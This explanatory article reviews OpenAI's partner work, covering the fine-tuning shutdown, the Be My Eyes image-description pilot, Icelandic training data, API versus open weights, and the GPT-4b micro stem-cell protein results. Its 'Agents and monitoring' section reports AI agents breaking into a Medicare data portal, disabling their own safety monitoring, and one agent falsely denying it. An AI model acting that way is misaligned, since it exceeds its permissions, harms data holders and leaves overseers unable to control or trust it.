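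Developers also objected to what they could no longer do. One complained that OpenAI's products now left no room for machine learning experiments. In another thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a developer suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money and said the change hurt the main appeal of its services. The code in the Cookbook's baseball recipe should also no longer run as written, because OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of the recipe's base model, babbage-002, for September 2026 and of fine-tuned versions for October.

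Developers can still fine-tune elsewhere. Sawers notes that Google offers fine-tuning for Gemini, Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude, and anyone can train an open-weight model. He also quotes Laurie Voss, head of developer relations at Arize, who thinks a few companies with specialist teams are training models more than ever, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Arize sells software to the second group, but Voss's view matches what OpenAI told its customers.

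OpenAI is recruiting people to do similar work inside the company, on the team that turns developers' workflows into evals and training data. According to the job advertisement, a new researcher might also build automatic graders and practice environments that imitate the tools in a real product. The team studies patterns in API use and records of what expert users' agents did to find failures that training could fix, and it helps decide which fixes go into major training runs.

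A customer with a fine-tuned model could choose the examples and decide what counted as a good answer. Under this arrangement, OpenAI makes those choices, and a fix can reach every customer who uses the next model. A failure that affects only one company is less likely to be worth including in a major training run. The advertisement also does not specify which customers' records the team may study or whether those customers must agree.

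## Work with customers and partners: from GPT-4 to protein design

A few customers have influenced OpenAI's models more directly, because they got access before release and worked with OpenAI's staff. When Power spoke to Arize in 2023, he had been working with such partners for two years. Morgan Stanley was using OpenAI's models to organise its internal knowledge, Stripe to fight fraud, Khan Academy to tutor students and the start-up Harvey to do legal work.

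OpenAI and its partners chose which of these projects to publicise, as with the embeddings customers. Their reports rarely have a control group, so they can't show how well the same people would have done without the model.

### Be My Eyes

Power's favourite example was Be My Eyes, a Danish start-up whose app connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers. The user points a phone camera at something, such as a food label, and a volunteer describes it over a video call. GPT-4 could take images as well as text, but in the spring of 2023 Power said only Be My Eyes had access to image input. The company used it to build a new feature, Be My AI, which describes a photo the user sends and answers questions about it.

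Power said that the model answered within 10 seconds, while a volunteer might take five minutes. But Be My Eyes says on its help page that the average wait for a volunteer is less than 10 seconds. The page is undated and describes the current service, so Power may have been right about 2023, but speed is no longer much of a reason to choose the AI.

His other argument, that people didn't like to bother a volunteer with trivial questions, has held up better. He had seen them use the model to read fashion magazines. Be My Eyes' *How AI and Humans Are Transforming Accessibility* (2025) describes a woman who prefers the AI when her kitchen is messy, because no stranger sees it. The company's chief executive, Mike Buckley, said that use of the AI had soared and that calls to volunteers had also risen. This would fit with people asking the AI things they would never have asked a volunteer. But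 the service also grew from 500,000 blind and low-vision users in 2023 to more than a million by the time of Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*, and more users would make more calls anyway.

### What the pilot found and changed

According to OpenAI's customer story *Be My Eyes*, a few of the start-up's employees began testing the feature in early February 2023. OpenAI's report on the image model's risks and testing, *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), gives the fullest account of what followed. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried Be My AI between March and early August. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

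Testers complained that the model confidently made basic mistakes, such as telling one of them about a dish that was not on the menu. OpenAI reported that errors became noticeably rarer and less serious during the pilot, and that testers noticed that the model read printed text better and gave more detailed descriptions. It published no error counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street, and let them switch to a volunteer at any point.

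The biggest dispute was about faces. Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, was one of the testers. In *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a July 2023 New York Times report in Deccan Herald, he described how the app had used one photo to tell him which hotel dispenser held shampoo and which held conditioner. The app later stopped describing people's faces to him, for privacy reasons. He thought he should have the same information as a sighted person.

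OpenAI had several reasons. The model could recognise public figures, and Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, said it might invent a name for someone less famous. Illinois and some European jurisdictions require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric data. OpenAI also worried about what the model might say about a person's gender or emotions.

Redmond, writing on the website of the sight-loss charity Vision Ireland, described furious arguments in Facebook groups, where some users blamed Be My Eyes. The company replied on 18 September with *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It said its users were asking for descriptions of faces, not names, and that without descriptions they couldn't check their own appearance or enjoy family photos.

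OpenAI largely accepted that distinction when it announced the wider release a week later. It said it was designing a way for Be My AI to describe faces without identifying anyone. It had also trained the model to refuse requests to name people, and in internal tests the model refused more than 98% of them. Some of the evidence behind the new safeguards came from a separate trial with over a thousand testers, whose requests OpenAI sampled to see how often they asked the model to identify people, give medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

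The pilot therefore influenced the product, as Power said work with partners should. But the testers didn't control the result. They asked for face descriptions, which OpenAI removed and later promised to restore.

### How well it works in daily life

Independent researchers have since studied how blind people use these tools. For *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of Be My AI. Its descriptions still included made-up details and errors about people's age or gender. Users checked its answers against sounds and their memory of a place, or asked a person.

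In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured how often a tool like Be My AI is wrong, which interviews can't show. They built an app that imitated such tools and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Twenty blind and low-vision people used it for two weeks and submitted 551 diary entries. The app's first descriptions of their photos scored an average of 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, while an older kind of image-captioning model had scored 1.96 in the researchers' earlier diary study. Satisfaction was also higher, at 4.13 out of 5 compared with 2.76. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, but the difference in accuracy is large.

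The app did much worse on follow-up questions. Participants asked 626 of them, and the model got 22.2% wrong and declined to answer another 10.8%. For questions about text and graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained something invented, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Participants asked about medicines and food safety, although Be My Eyes warns against those uses. They rated the answers fairly trustworthy, at 3.76 out of 5.

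All of them were experienced users of such apps, and beginners might catch fewer mistakes. Power's usual advice was to have an expert check the output, but a blind person alone with a pill bottle often can't check it, so a volunteer is still the safer choice there.

### Teaching GPT-4 Icelandic

Iceland's government wanted OpenAI's models to speak better Icelandic, so that Icelanders wouldn't have to switch to English to use them. The language-technology company Miðeind had fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. For GPT-4, 40 volunteers picked the best of four answers to each prompt and edited it into an ideal one for use as training data, according to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*. OpenAI said this method produced results with just 100 examples, though GPT-4 still made grammatical mistakes after the first round.

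According to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), by Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, OpenAI had by then received access to much more data, over four billion words of Icelandic text, and had used Icelandic data in GPT-4 Turbo and every later model. This is stronger evidence than the Be My Eyes pilot that a partner's work changed how OpenAI trained its models. Scores on Miðeind's benchmarks improved gradually with each update, but the models were getting better in general, so it is hard to tell how much the Icelandic data contributed.

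### API-only access and open weights

Be My Eyes sent photos to OpenAI rather than running its own copy of GPT-4, so OpenAI could change what the model would describe. Power thought this was the right arrangement for the most capable models.

Power expected both open and closed models to last, and he said that the open-source community produced innovations that would be harder to make with closed models. OpenAI had itself openly released its speech-to-text model, Whisper. But he argued that people can do more serious harm with more capable models, and that an API lets OpenAI watch for new kinds of misuse. For example, OpenAI could not have sampled testers' requests if the testers had been running the model on their own computers.

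The strongest case for open weights starts from the same control. When OpenAI blocked face descriptions, people who depended on them lost them at once. With the weights, Be My Eyes could have kept the earlier version running and taken responsibility for complying with privacy law. It also wouldn't have needed to send OpenAI pictures of its users' homes and medicines. Outside researchers could have studied the model's internal workings and repeated each other's tests on a version that never changed. One company's decision also applied to everybody when developers lost self-serve fine-tuning in 2026.

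However, as OpenAI had pointed out in defending the API, it couldn't take the weights back from a fraudster either. Whether to release a model's weights or offer it through an API depends on how much harm its worst users could do and how much of that monitoring would prevent. OpenAI has since decided this model by model. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The same week, it launched the more capable GPT-5 through ChatGPT and the API, without releasing the weights.

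### Agents and monitoring

In 2023, Power had doubts about agents, and not only because the demonstrations were brittle. He was more excited about plugins, OpenAI's add-ons for ChatGPT, because he saw them as a first step that simply gave the model extra information. He said that models acting in the world would need much more monitoring before people could trust them.

Events in 2026 support him. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). One of its agents had broken into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

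Power's case for keeping models behind an API assumes that OpenAI can see what they are doing. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. With agents, the company also has to stop the model from interfering with the monitoring.

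### GPT-4b micro and the redesigned proteins

In August 2025 OpenAI published results from a partnership with Retro Biosciences, a start-up that works on ageing. OpenAI had built a model for a single scientific field, GPT-4b micro, and tested it with Retro. The credits list Power and Retro's chief executive, Joe Betts-LaCroix, under leadership. Because the credits list three other people as leads for developing the model and others as leads for the science, Power probably directed the project on OpenAI's side.

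A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write each of the 20 common kinds as a letter, so a language model can read and write proteins as text. OpenAI started from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences, with some biology text and data on three-dimensional structure. It added context to many of the sequences, including written descriptions, related proteins from other species and proteins known to interact with them. A scientist could then put the same kinds of context in a prompt and ask for a protein with particular properties.

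OpenAI found that larger models trained on more data did better on computer benchmarks for proteins. But it didn't think those scores showed whether a model would be useful in a laboratory, so it needed a partner who could make the proteins and test them in cells.

Retro chose the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that turn adult cells into stem cells, which can become any type of cell in the body. Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the method, but typically fewer than 0.1% of cells convert, and the process can take three weeks or more. The team set out to improve two of the four proteins, SOX2 and KLF4, which are 317 and 513 amino acids long. With 20 choices at each position, there are $20^{830}$, or about $10^{1080}$, possible pairs of sequences. Laboratories usually change a few amino acids at a time, so they can search only a tiny fraction of them.

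Retro's scientists put the model's proposals into human skin and connective-tissue cells and counted how many showed markers, molecules that appear as a cell becomes a stem cell. Over 30% of the SOX2 variants did better than the natural protein, although they differed from it by more than 100 amino acids on average. For KLF4, the team used a stricter comparison, the best mixtures from the SOX2 round. Fourteen variants, nearly 50% of those tested, did better than these mixtures.

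OpenAI compared these rates with fewer than 10% in typical screens and one success in 19 in an earlier attempt on KLF4. Fourteen hits at a rate of nearly 50% implies only about 29 candidates, and with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 65%. Even 30% is well above the earlier rates. But the earlier experiments had different aims, and OpenAI did not report trying another protein-design model on the same task. The results show that GPT-4b micro made good proposals, but not that it needed GPT-4o's knowledge of language to make them.

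### The 50-fold figure

The best SOX2 and KLF4 variants worked better together. OpenAI's headline result was that the variants raised the expression of stem cell markers more than 50-fold compared with the natural proteins. Unlike the customer stories, this experiment had a control group of cells that received the natural proteins.

The headline figure is hard to interpret because the control group was close to zero. A 50-fold increase could mean that the share of cells showing a marker rose from 0.1% with the natural proteins to 5% with the new ones, or from only 0.02% to 1%. The ratio is undefined if the baseline is exactly zero, and on day 10 OpenAI detected no cells with two of the late markers in the control group. OpenAI did not give the two percentages behind its figure.

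Day 10 is also early in a process that usually takes three weeks. Late markers appeared several days sooner with the new proteins, so part of the gap may come from faster conversion rather than from more cells converting in the end. Faster conversion would still be useful to a laboratory.

In a second experiment, the team used a different delivery method on another type of cell, taken from three donors over 50. Within seven days, more than 30% of the cells began to show key markers. Cell lines from this experiment had normal chromosomes and could develop into all three basic tissue layers of an embryo, which is much stronger evidence of real stem cells than a marker alone. For comparison, OpenAI used stem cell lines that contractors had made with the natural proteins, and it did not describe a control group treated the same way.

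Researchers had also achieved large gains without a language model. According to *Induced pluripotent stem cell reprogramming*, a 2026 review, Zhu and colleagues raised efficiency about 100-fold by attaching part of another protein to the factors. *The progress of induced pluripotent stem cells derived from pigs* describes "super-SOX", an engineered factor that greatly improved the process in humans and four other species. Laboratories use different cells and baselines, so nobody can rank the methods by these multiples.

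OpenAI also tested whether the new proteins helped cells repair DNA damage, which builds up with age. The team damaged cells with a chemotherapy drug and measured the breaks that remained. One SOX2 variant did better than the natural factors, with a p-value of 0.04. This means a difference at least that large would appear about 4% of the time if there were no real effect. The team reported at least three comparisons, and a standard correction for that many would make this result statistically insignificant, so it justifies a larger test but is not good evidence of rejuvenation.

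### From a dish to a patient

Markers show that cells in a dish are changing. To treat a patient, doctors would have to turn the stem cells into the right tissue, get it to survive in the body and make sure no leftover stem cells form tumours. Then they would need trials to show patients benefit. Contrary Research's *Retro Biosciences* dates the company's first human trial to December 2025, but that doesn't mean the redesigned proteins have reached patients, because Retro also works on other approaches, including autophagy, the way cells break down their own waste.

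Power said in the announcement that with such tools "problems that once took years can shift in days". That may be true of proposing new proteins, but the cells still took a week or more to respond, and clinical trials take years.

OpenAI disclosed that its chief executive, Sam Altman, invests in Retro, and said that its research team had formed the collaboration. McKay, in *OpenAI Partners with Retro Biosciences to Engineer Stem Cell Proteins with AI*, puts Altman's investment at $180 million. The project's success would therefore help a company Altman has invested in as well as OpenAI. McKay also quotes the Harvard ageing researcher Vadim Gladyshev, who consults for Retro, as saying that a better method would be extremely useful for cells that are hard to reprogram.

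OpenAI says the team repeated the result with several donors, cell types and delivery methods. There appears to be no journal paper yet, and no replication by another laboratory. GPT-4b micro is not broadly available, but other scientists would need only the sequences of the new proteins to check the main result. OpenAI's announcement gives labels for the proteins, such as RS4 and RK1, but not their sequences.
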